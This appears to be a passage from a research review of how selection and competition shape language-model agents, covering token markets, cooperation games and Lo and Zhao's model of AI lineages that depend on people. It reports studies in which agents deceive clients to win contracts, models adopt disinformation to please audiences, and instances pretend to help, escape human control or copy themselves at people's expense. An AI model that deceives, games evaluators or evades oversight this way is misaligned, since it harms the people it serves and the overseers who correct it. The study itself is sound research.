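Price's equation shows why this is enough to reduce accuracy. Suppose an agent's fitness w falls in a straight line as its token use T rises, so that w = k − mT, where k and m are constants. If A is accuracy and copying is exact, then

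⟨w⟩ × Δ(average A) = cov(w, A) = −m × cov(T, A).

Accuracy has no effect on fitness here, but average accuracy falls as long as agents that write more tend to be more accurate.

Language models often need to write out intermediate steps to solve a problem. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave models the same mathematics questions with 31 different prompts. They found that most questions have a minimum number of tokens below which a model usually fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% when it wrote only the answer (about 8 tokens) and 81% when it worked step by step (about 324 tokens).

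But the same model scored 77% with 130 tokens when the prompt told it to use only numbers and equations. A charge on tokens can therefore remove padding before it reduces accuracy, if such prompts arise. They evidently didn't become dominant in the market experiment. Multiplying five-digit numbers may take more than 100 tokens of working, or the rewriting may seldom have produced a compact method. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model on one task, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

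In evolutionary terms, this is antagonistic pleiotropy, which probably also made Lenski's *E. coli* more susceptible to antibiotics. Accuracy brought no advantage in the token market, which paid the same for right and wrong answers, but it brought none in the control either and did not fall there. This rules out decay through disuse as the cause of the loss.

The loss was also unusually easy to reverse, unlike the decay of genes in bacteria. All the agents still ran the same model, so a lineage could regain its accuracy as soon as someone rewrote its prompt.

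### From a capability to a value

Accuracy at arithmetic is a capability, whereas an instruction to double-check one's work is closer to a value, at least in the broad sense of an inherited disposition. Prompts with the opposite instruction did better in the token market. However, an agent that gives a wrong answer without showing its working is not necessarily lying. The experiment shows how a market can remove a trait it doesn't reward, but it provides little evidence about how easily honesty or concern for others would disappear.

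The two markets also differ in two rules, the fine and the token charge, so a comparison between them cannot isolate the effect of either. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both traits. Their averages allow a rough prediction. The final agents in the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. If a market charged 1 unit per token and fined mistakes by F, the careful agents would do better when

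0.84 × F > 283,

which means a fine above about 337 units. With the original fine of 500, customers would have to catch about two thirds of the mistakes. Both types would lose money at 100 units per answer, so the payment would have to rise as well. The calculation also ignores prompts between the two extremes, which might beat both.

To test a value directly, researchers would have to separate it from ability. They could ask each agent to report whether it had checked its answer, and compare the report with the transcript. They could then compete two equally large sets of prompts, identical except for one sentence asking for a truthful report, much as Cooper competed fresh ribose mutants against their ancestor. The change in the ratio of the two sets would give the selection coefficient of honesty. The market and its comparison market would have to differ in only one rule, and a control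 without selection would have to replace agents at the same rate. Finally, they could test the survivors where honesty brought no disadvantage, to see whether the disposition had disappeared or was just not being expressed.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to such a test, because it measures how much agents give up for a group. Language-model agents played a game in which a group had to reach a shared target and each player gained by leaving the contributions to others. When the researchers selected models by their payoff within a single small group, the model that contributed least did best. At one high level of risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when the researchers chose models at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model. Selection was among existing models, however,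 not altered copies of one model.

### Training on an audience's preferences

Competition can change a model's behaviour without any selection among copies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

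With that variant, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in election messages rose for both models.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again on average, but disinformation in election messages did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The side effects of pleasing an audience therefore depend on the model and the audience. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but both kinds of training relied on the audience's choices. Training another set of models on randomly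 chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from those choices, as the control did in the market experiment.

### Agents that revised their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that bid for contracts. Each agent had a profile of its real skills, prices and deadlines that the client could not see. In the paper's example, neither bidder could meet all the client's requirements, so both had a reason to misrepresent themselves. After one session, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions.

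When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48% after this revision, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Even before any revision, each of the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions. The revision also changed everything else about how the agents bid, so the extra falsehoods may explain only part of their success.

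Advice to be honest only partly worked. In a smaller test, Gemini won every contract after a revision guided by this advice, but about 40% of its turns still contained falsehoods.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues shows that an agent under pressure to win may adopt more deceptive instructions by itself. Dafoe had this kind of change in mind when he wrote of decision makers who sacrifice a value to compete. Ying and colleagues also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which would mean that a population of deceivers could resist invasion by honest agents. Their experiment can't establish that, because the agents revised themselves only once and no agent left copies or replaced another.

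### Beliefs that pass the test

Eicher (2026) simulates selection among copies in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, but uses abstract entities in place of language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a real value to the world. Only the score affects how often the model is copied. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well and does harm.

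The outcome depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between test scores and real value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π.

The share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when test scores are uncorrelated with real value (ρ = 0) and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Selection raised the share to about 35% when ρ was 0. When the correlation was perfect, no deceptive beliefs remained.

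In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. When it supplied 50%, the final figure was about 55%. The true starting share in the first case was above 10%, because the other two clusters also contain some beliefs that score well and do harm, so the increase was smaller than the roughly threefold rise from 10% to 32%.

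Eicher also tried to reduce deception. Making the evaluators steadily better at recognising real value lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' test scores. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not raise scores and slightly reduced the models' real value. Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation reduced the deceptive share without a significant loss in scores, lowering it by 8.7 points. Mutation helped because it introduces new variants, whereas inheritance alone can only change the shares of existing models. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

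## Cooperation among language-model agents under individual and group selection

Each agent in the token market earned or lost money on its own. When agents depend on one another's work, a market can favour either the most profitable individuals or the most profitable groups. The signalling robots evolved very differently under these two kinds of selection. Luis Celiktemel and colleagues examined both among language-model agents in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). The inherited part of each agent was its prompt. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, the prompts stayed prosocial under group selection but collapsed into defection under individual selection, meaning that agents took the benefits of cooperation without contributing.

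### How much of the reward must depend on the group

Selection can also combine individual and group performance. *Group-level selection avoids the tragedy of the commons* (2020) simulates evolving agents that are simpler than language models. Each agent's reproductive success depends partly on its own payoff and partly on its group's average. The more weight the group's average had, the more easily cooperation evolved.

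A short calculation shows why. Suppose N agents can each put one unit into a pot, which grows k-fold before they divide it equally. Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by k/N − 1 and the group's average by (k − 1)/N. If a fraction g of the agent's reward depends on the group's average and the rest on its own payoff, contributing raises its reward when

k > N − g(N − 1).

With purely individual rewards (g = 0), the pot must grow by more than a factor of the group size N for selection to favor cooperation. In groups of five the threshold is 5, the value at which cooperation began to evolve in the simulation without group-level selection. Any growth is enough when rewards are purely group-based (g = 1).

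The formula also shows that the larger the group, the more of each agent's reward must depend on the group for contributing to benefit the agent. If the pot doubles, that share must exceed two thirds in groups of four and 98% in groups of 64. A firm that copies AI agents partly on their own results and partly on their team's could therefore sustain contributions in small teams but lose them in large ones, even if it weights the two the same way in both.

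### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of group size when rewards were purely individual. The study simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user's setup combined a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with an attitude, either Collective or Selfish. Users could copy each other's setups, so the inherited traits were the model and the attitude, and no weights were retrained.

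The assistants followed strategies written in advance. For each attitude, the researchers asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into computer code. They collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game. A user who adopted a new setup received a random strategy from the matching set, because the researchers assumed that people can tell each other which model and attitude they use but seldom know exactly what their assistant does.

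The assistants played three games, each for 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which doubles before all players share it.
- In the collective risk game, every player receives two units if at least half of them contribute. Players who don't contribute also keep one unit.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows. Each can take a modest amount or twice as much, and if everyone takes the larger amount in the first round, nothing is left.

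Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a free-rider. After several games in random groups, each user compared payoffs with one random user from the whole population. The chance of copying the other's setup was 50% if they had earned the same and at most 73% if the other had earned more. Occasional mutations changed a user's model or attitude at random. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at a game's lowest possible total payoff and 100% at its highest.

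| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The collapse in groups of 64 was almost complete. Even the 23% in the collective risk game is no better than the 24% players would have earned if nobody had ever contributed. A group scores lowest in that game when it falls one contributor short, because its contributors give up their contributions and get nothing in return.

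The results for groups of four are less encouraging than they look, because about half the users should have been Collective on average even without selection. Mutation was as likely to make a Selfish user Collective as to do the reverse. Compared with an even split, selection still worked against the Collective attitude in two of the three games and favoured it only slightly in the third.

The Collective share also doesn't explain the 91% welfare in the common pool game. By the end, 84% of users in groups of four had chosen Gemini, and they were split almost evenly between the Collective and Selfish attitudes. Selection had spread a model whose strategies happened to preserve the resource well in groups of that size, even when all four players were Selfish.

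### Why smaller groups helped

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups helped because chance makes some of them entirely cooperative, which is much the same reason that having few founders per well helped the engineered *E. coli*. If half the population is Collective, one in 16 random groups of four has only Collective members, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

Chance grouping alone is not enough to sustain cooperation, though. In the public goods game, a player in a group of four gets back half of each unit it contributes, so it loses half a unit per round whoever its partners are. A player that always contributes therefore earns less on average than one that never does, even if some lucky groups do very well. In a group of 64, it loses 0.97 units because almost all of the benefit goes to others. The yeast that kept 1% of its sugar survived on an even smaller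 private share, but only because the first traces of sugar are worth so much to a starving cell.

What can rescue contributors is the ability to stop. Consider a strict rule under which a player contributes in the first round and continues only while everyone else does. Against players that never contribute, it loses 1 − 2/n units in the first round, where n is the group size, and nothing afterwards. If all its partners follow the same rule, it gains an extra unit in each of the remaining 19 rounds. If a share p of the population follows the rule, it does better than never contributing when

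19 × p^(n − 1) > 1 − 2/n.

In groups of four, the rule spreads once about 30% of the population follows it. In groups of 64, it needs about 95%, because one free-rider among 63 partners ends the cooperation.

This simplifies the real strategies, some of which were more forgiving. In tests with four players, Gemini's Collective strategies for the public goods game came closest to the strict rule, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing whenever at least one other player had. A forgiving rule sustains cooperation in a large group despite a few free-riders, but it also keeps rewarding them. One player among 64 rarely determines whether the others keep contributing, so it has little to lose by stopping.

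Some of the damage in large groups arose without any selection. When Willis and colleagues filled groups of 64 entirely with Gemini's Collective strategies for the common pool game, welfare reached only about 50%, while Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies still did well at that size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interaction among language models can strengthen their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. A developer who tests agents in groups of four may therefore learn little about how they behave in larger groups, even without selection.

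The simulation also leaves out much that could protect cooperation. Its users could not negotiate, build reputations or exclude anyone, and they chose their setups by payoff alone, without brand loyalty or concern about how their assistant earned its money. The results changed with the strength of selection, but larger groups remained riskier.

### One table or many

Adding agents can also help cooperation if the new agents form other groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* kept the group size at six and varied how many agents competed. Each population again inherited a choice of model, this time one of five.

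Each game had six players, who started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units. If total contributions reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a disaster wiped out everything they had left with probability p. Split equally, the target required 20 units from each player, or 2 per round.

Players at the same table share the same outcome, so whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, unless they are certain to lose everything. Selection within a table therefore favoured the smallest contributor, usually Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 units in every round, which left no surplus to make up for a partner that stopped early. Tables of only Gemini agents always reached the target, but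 tables of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Suppose both models always follow these patterns, missing the target carries a 90% chance of disaster, and one Qwen agent plays with five Gemini agents. The group contributes 118 units, 2 short of the target. Each agent can then expect to keep a tenth of its remaining units, which is 2.0 of 20 for each Gemini agent and 2.2 of 22 for the Qwen agent. By withholding 2 units, the Qwen agent lowers its own expected payoff by almost 18, but it still expects to keep more than any agent it competes with.

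In a larger population, some Gemini agents sit at tables without the Qwen agent and keep all 20 units. The table below extends the calculation to populations of different sizes, each with one Qwen agent and the rest Gemini, all seated at random.

| Chance of disaster | Qwen agent | Gemini average, 6 agents | Gemini average, 7 agents | Gemini average, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
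| 50% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16.9 |

At 50% and 90% risk, adding one agent puts Gemini ahead. This agrees with the full analysis, which used measured payoffs for every mix of two models and found the switch at seven or eight agents. At 10% risk, the Qwen agent stays ahead in all three populations, and the full analysis also favoured Qwen at low risk whether the population had 6 agents or 30. Missing the target matters less at 10% risk, where a group does best by contributing nothing and accepting the gamble, which would leave each player with 36 units on average.

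The calculation covers only the first step of an invasion. In the reverse case, a lone Gemini agent among Qwen agents would fall slightly behind, because its extra 2 units would not save the table. Which model wins therefore depends partly on how easily a rare type can get past that stage by chance. Gemini's success at moderate and high risk held up in even larger populations and under stronger selection, but not under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the other models.

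It is also doubtful that selection favoured concern for the group. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own final payout mattered reduced its average contribution at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3. Qwen's dropout rate in the last round also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The models seem to have had fixed habits before the game began, and selection acted on those habits as they appeared under one particular prompt. Rewriting the prompt could change how the same models rank.

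### Group size and population size

The two studies appear to disagree about whether more agents are bad for cooperation because they varied different things. Willis and colleagues kept 512 users in competition and raised the number who shared each good from 4 to 64, which reduced each agent's influence on its own outcome and made the groups more alike. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* kept six agents sharing each good and raised the number in competition from 6 to 30. The larger pool allowed agents in successful groups to outcompete agents in failing ones, much as global competition helped iron-sharing bacteria when local competition did not.

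For a firm, this suggests that a thousand agents in teams of four could be safer than 64 agents sharing one budget, provided that agents compete across teams. But the studies used different games and different versions of the models, and neither varied both population size and group size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a larger population changed both which models met at a table and whom they competed with. The bacterial experiments separated those two effects by changing only how many descendants each tube supplied. A similar experiment with language-model agents could keep the tables the same and change only whether an agent copies its tablemates or anyone in the population.

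### Pairs that play repeatedly

Cooperation has done better when agents meet in pairs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated populations using those strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same method to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. Pairs of strategies then played 1,000 rounds. In simulated populations of 12, agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and the copying continued until all 12 had the same attitude. An agent inherited an attitude and drew its strategies from the set written for that attitude, so here too the models' weights stayed the same.

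Zúñiga Bolívar tested every model with three styles of prompt. When the attitudes started equally common, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral attitude won most often in the other two. Neutral strategies also mostly cooperated. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27% of runs, compared with the third expected by chance.

The payoffs explain this result. With the most direct prompt, two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies playing each other earned 2.98 points each per round, while two aggressive ones earned 1.00 each. When a cooperative strategy played an aggressive one, both earned about 1.89. The aggressive strategy gained almost no advantage over the cooperative one because a player with only one partner knows whom to punish. In an anonymous group of 64, a player that withholds its contribution in protest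 also harms the other contributors.

This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the large-group study. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves the question open, mentioning selection method and population size as possible reasons. Population size alone seems unlikely to explain the conflict, since the large-group study had 512 users in both conditions, yet cooperation fared much better in groups of four.

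Cooperative agents lost their advantage under harder conditions. Zúñiga Bolívar started some populations with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and reversed each move with a probability of 10%, so players sometimes punished partners who had meant to cooperate. Aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77% of runs. They would have won about 67% by chance, because they began as two-thirds of the population, and they exceeded that figure in only three of the 12 combinations. Together, the errors and the aggressive majority mostly removed selection for cooperation without creating much selection against it. With the same starting majority but no errors, aggressive agents won less often than chance would predict in all 12 combinations.

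Aggressive agents also took over more often when a model criticised and rewrote its first strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of evenly balanced runs they won rose from 2% to 23%. The cooperative bias may therefore come partly from the models' lack of skill at writing exploitative strategies, and if so, it could weaken as they improve. GPT-5.4 Mini is a partial exception, because rewriting raised its aggressive wins only from 2% to 4% and its cooperative wins from 53% to 70%.

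Inherited prompts can also sustain cooperation in two-player games. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents running GPT-4o played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in various networks. The agents' strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which the researchers copied and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and network, but its stability depended heavily on both. A network limits which agents interact, as the edge of a yeast colony does for cells, so population structure may have helped sustain cooperation here as well.

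The earliest of these studies, by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, had mixed results. Its agents played a donor game, in which one player gives up something so that another gains more. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, the higher-scoring half of the agents survived in each of ten generations, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Agents therefore inherited written strategies, but only loosely. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. The study had no control without selection, so each model's writing habits could explain part of these changes. The agents also knew the rules of the game and could plan for it, unlike the agents in the token market.

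### A simulated society of hunter-gatherers

*Why Are We Moral* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more complex setting, in which selfish agents fared worst. Language-model agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, robbed one another and had children. Each agent's prompt gave it one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, while kin-focused agents also cared about their relatives. Reciprocal agents cared about others who showed similar concern, and universal agents cared about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type without mutation.

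Across 20 runs in four settings, selection strongly disfavoured selfishness, and the reciprocal and universal types survived most consistently. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to cooperation and mutual help. Hunting large animals was dangerous alone and safer in a group, and selfish agents also tended to eliminate one another. The most successful type varied between settings, partly because judging whether others deserved help took effort.

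The rules of this society gave selfish agents a further handicap. Newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from a parent to survive, but the researchers defined selfish agents as parents that give their children no care. Some of the selfish type's failure therefore follows from the definition. Copied AI agents need no childhood, so a selfish lineage of them would not face this handicap.

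## A model of AI lineages that depend on people

Copied AI agents depend on people for hardware, electricity and repairs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that this dependence can preserve behaviour that helps people, but only if people direct their support to the agents that helped them. In their model, selection can undermine that arrangement too.

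### Helpful and self-directed instances

In this model, an instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference AI model. A lineage consists of the instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

In each cycle, an instance either provides a service to people, which uses a fraction c of its resources, or spends all of them on making more copies. Lo and Zhao call these actions "aligned" and "self-directed". The only trait a lineage passes on is the probability that an instance helps. Because instances choose independently and a lineage has very many of them, this probability is also the share of instances that help.

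Instances in a lineage depend on the same weights, hardware and infrastructure, so they can all fail together. This happens with probability p in each cycle. After a failure, an instance leaves hA copies by restoring itself, plus hH more if people restore it. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so when s is one half, an instance's behaviour makes no difference to whether they restore it. In normal cycles, a self-directed instance leaves m copies, and people may also give out rewards worth mB copies, with the same accuracy s.

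| | Copies after a normal cycle | Copies after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | m(1 − c + sB) | s × hH + hA |
| Self-directed instance | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s) × hH + hA |

### Why benefits to everyone do not protect helpfulness

Suppose helpful instances make people richer, and people respond by building more data centres. Every lineage, including those that contributed nothing, can use the new data centres, but only the helpful lineage has given up resources. It therefore grows more slowly than its rivals and becomes rarer. Lo and Zhao show that when s is one half, the lineage that never helps grows fastest, however much all the lineages depend on people. Iron-sharing bacteria had a similar problem when they competed only inside their own tube.

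Targeted rewards can solve this. Let r = 2s − 1, which is the difference between a helpful instance's chance of a reward and a self-directed one's. In a normal cycle, helping then gains an instance mrB copies and loses it mc. Full helpfulness grows fastest if

rB ≥ c.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accurate targeting in place of relatedness. In both, r measures how reliably the benefit reaches carriers of the helpful trait. If helping uses 10% of an instance's resources and people target rewards with 95% accuracy, r is 0.9, so the reward must be worth at least 11.1% of a normal cycle's copies.

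### Helpfulness as insurance

When helping isn't rewarded, it always slows copying in normal cycles. It can still benefit a lineage as insurance against disastrous cycles, because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle and one disaster can cancel the gains of many good cycles.

In this example, one of 50 cycles has a shared failure, so p is 2%, and c is 10%. People restore only helpful instances, and no instance can restore itself. If a share f of the lineage helps, helping multiplies the lineage's size by 1 − 0.1f in each of the 49 normal cycles, and only the share f survives the failure. The table gives f × (1 − 0.1f)^49, the lineage's final size compared with one whose instances all helped without any loss of size.

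| Share of instances that help | Relative size after 50 cycles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

A lineage that never helps dies out when the failure happens. A lineage that always helps falls far behind before the failure, and the lineage that helps a fifth of the time ends up 13 times as large.

For any s above one half, Lo and Zhao derive the share that grows fastest without rewards:

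helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r.

If the formula gives a negative number, the share is 0, and if it gives more than 1, the share is 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of helping. The next term subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. With p at 2% and c at 10%, the results are:

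| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration as a share of human capacity (hA/hH) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 13.4% or more | 0% |
| 85.5% or less | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect targeting, helpfulness therefore disappears once AI can restore itself about 20% as well as people can restore it.

Small rewards substantially increase the helpful share. At 95% accuracy with no self-restoration, a reward worth 5% of a normal cycle's copies raises it from 14.6% to 31%. A reward of 9% is enough to make full helpfulness the best policy, slightly below the 11.1% needed without the insurance.

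### How the protection can disappear

A lineage can also insure itself, for instance by putting resources into backup systems. Once a unit of resources produces more restoration this way than through helping people, the fastest-growing lineage stops helping altogether. The change is abrupt because both uses of resources serve the same purpose, and selection favours the more efficient one.

Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, each instance gets less as the population grows, so hH falls and hA/hH rises. In the example where 3.7% helpfulness remains, a population increase of about a third would eliminate it. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human repairs; otherwise, later failures shrink the population and helpfulness may return. This dilution matters most for repairs that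 people must make one machine at a time. A software patch can serve every copy, and Lo and Zhao leave dilution out when modeling such repairs.

People may also stop targeting. Evaluating AI behaviour takes effort, but the resulting helpfulness may benefit everyone, so targeting is itself a public good. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of people, those who target and those who restore instances indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally, the targeting type dies out, and the AI's helpfulness then disappears too.

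If people who target keep some of the benefit, targeting can last, but only once enough people do it. With p and c as before, no self-restoration, and targeters who are 95% accurate, more than 79% of people must target before selection favours any helpfulness. Below that level, targeting brings no benefit. By contrast, yeast cells that make invertase gain when they are rare.

This part of the model is the least realistic, because people don't need to inherit a habit of evaluating AI. They can pay a public agency to do it and change its rules within a few years. But the incentive to leave the work to others is real.

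While people still control which systems are copied, they can also penalise self-directed instances directly, but harsher penalties are not always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an instance's copies by 10%, pretending to help reduces them by 15%, escaping human control reduces them by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Real helpfulness does best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. Self-direction does better if the penalty is smaller, and pretending does better if it is larger, because helpful instances then lose too many copies to mistaken penalties.

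Helpfulness established through control can also erode when control ends. Suppose people then restore instances whether or not they have been helpful, failures are rare, and helping reduces the number of copies an instance makes by 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of always-helpful to never-helpful instances would be about 8% of its starting value.

### How much helpfulness people need

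The helpful share that survives is the one that maximises the growth of the AI lineage, and it may be too low for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population in proportion to a number β₊, that self-directed activity lowers it in proportion to β₋, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no upper limit to AI's influence, people need a helpful share above

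β₋ ÷ (β₊ + β₋).

If a helpful instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, more than half of the instances must be helpful. The 20% in the best case above would be enough only if a helpful instance did more than four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm. At 14.6% the ratio would have to be almost six, and at 3.7% about 26.

In the model, if AI can outgrow the human population without human repairs, people eventually die out when helpfulness is too low. An AI population that cannot restore itself is less dangerous, because each failure destroys more of the AI population as people become scarce.

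When AI can restore itself and people's capacity for repairs grows with their numbers, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from the same starting point. In 52% of them, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Of the two sequences they present in detail, people prospered in the one with five failures in the first human generation and declined in the one with a single failure. The five early failures held back the AI population while people expanded their capacity to repair it, which made helping people more worthwhile for the AI.

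To see how demanding the requirements are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values for the model, with no self-restoration and no rewards. The favoured helpful share was large enough for people in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of a normal cycle's copies raised this to 36.4%. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody has good estimates of the parameters, especially how often shared failures occur.

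### Which assumptions matter most

The insurance depends on instances of one lineage behaving differently in the same cycle. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage act alike. The lineage then cannot keep some helpful instances in reserve, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With p at 2% and c at 10%, complete helpfulness wins only if people target with at least 99.4% accuracy, even when the lineage cannot restore itself. The 14.6% share at 95% accuracy therefore falls to zero. Real copies may be close to this extreme, as those of one Gemini model were in the disaster game.

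The failure must also affect the whole lineage at once. *Alignment by Socialization*, a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), shows how much this matters for agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and the rule 20% of the time, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. If all copies always face the same reward, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of them choose the task. The best share rises to 88% if they face the same reward only half of the time, and to 100% if each copy always faces its own reward.

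The same reasoning weakens the insurance that Lo and Zhao describe. If failures struck instances separately, a lineage would grow fastest by maximising its average number of copies. At 95% accuracy, helping would then be worthwhile only if human restoration gave an instance more than 5.4 times as many copies as a normal cycle does.

Lo and Zhao's results also describe the policy that selection eventually favours, which may take a very long time to spread. In their simulations of what happens after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to that policy. Developers would probably have redesigned the systems many times by then. Populations can change faster if agents do more than inherit a policy. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), another companion paper, proves that lineages that learn quickly enough adapt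 faster than those that change only through selection, and that lineages that also search for better policies adapt faster still.

Learning can also slow the loss of helpfulness. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that gives equal weight to everything it has experienced. If people have rewarded it 100 times for following a rule, it takes about 100 rewards for breaking the rule before the agent breaks it at least half of the time, although the agent is more likely than not to break it at least once within the first 12. An agent that forgets older experience changes much faster. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, it will break the rule at least half of the time after only seven rewards for doing so, however long its earlier training lasted.

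Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks that were first trained to predict which action people would reward, then trained in a setting that rewarded only the task. A network that kept retraining on its full history broke rules 12% of the time after 21 new experiences of each situation, while networks trained only on the latest experience broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four new experiences. A developer who keeps using the old training data could delay the erosion that Lo and Zhao describe, but selection would still favour agents that don't help.

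The prediction of human decline depends on the assumption that self-directed instances harm people. These instances spend all their resources on copying, but they may earn those resources by doing useful work for paying customers. If that work did as much good as the copying did harm, people could survive without any separate help from the instances. Lo and Zhao also measure human welfare only by population growth, so in their model a prosperous population that chose to have fewer children would count as declining.

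## How copying an AI agent differs from reproduction in a microbe

Comparisons between AI agents and microbes rely on the fact that both leave copies that inherit their traits. But a computer can copy an agent exactly, people usually decide which agents to copy, an owner can replace any copy with an earlier saved version, and an agent may be able to plan ahead. Some of these differences protect values, and others can speed up their loss.

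### How exact a copy can be

The ancestor of Lenski's *E. coli* made about one mutation per thousand copies of its genome. The genome has about 4.6 million DNA letters, so this is roughly one error in 4.6 billion letters. Much of this accuracy comes from proofreading and repair. Before those steps, DNA replication in general gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong (Boudry and Friederich, 2025, *The Selfish Machine?*). At that rate, a copy of a genome this size would contain about 46 errors on average.

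A computer can check its copies far more strictly. It can calculate a short number, called a checksum, from each file and discard any copy whose checksum differs from the original's. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged copy would pass about once in 10⁷⁷ times. If a computer copied the bits of a language model with 27 billion 16-bit weights as accurately as the bacterium copies DNA letters, each copy would contain about 94 wrong bits. Discarding the copies that fail the checksum reduces the expected number to practically zero.

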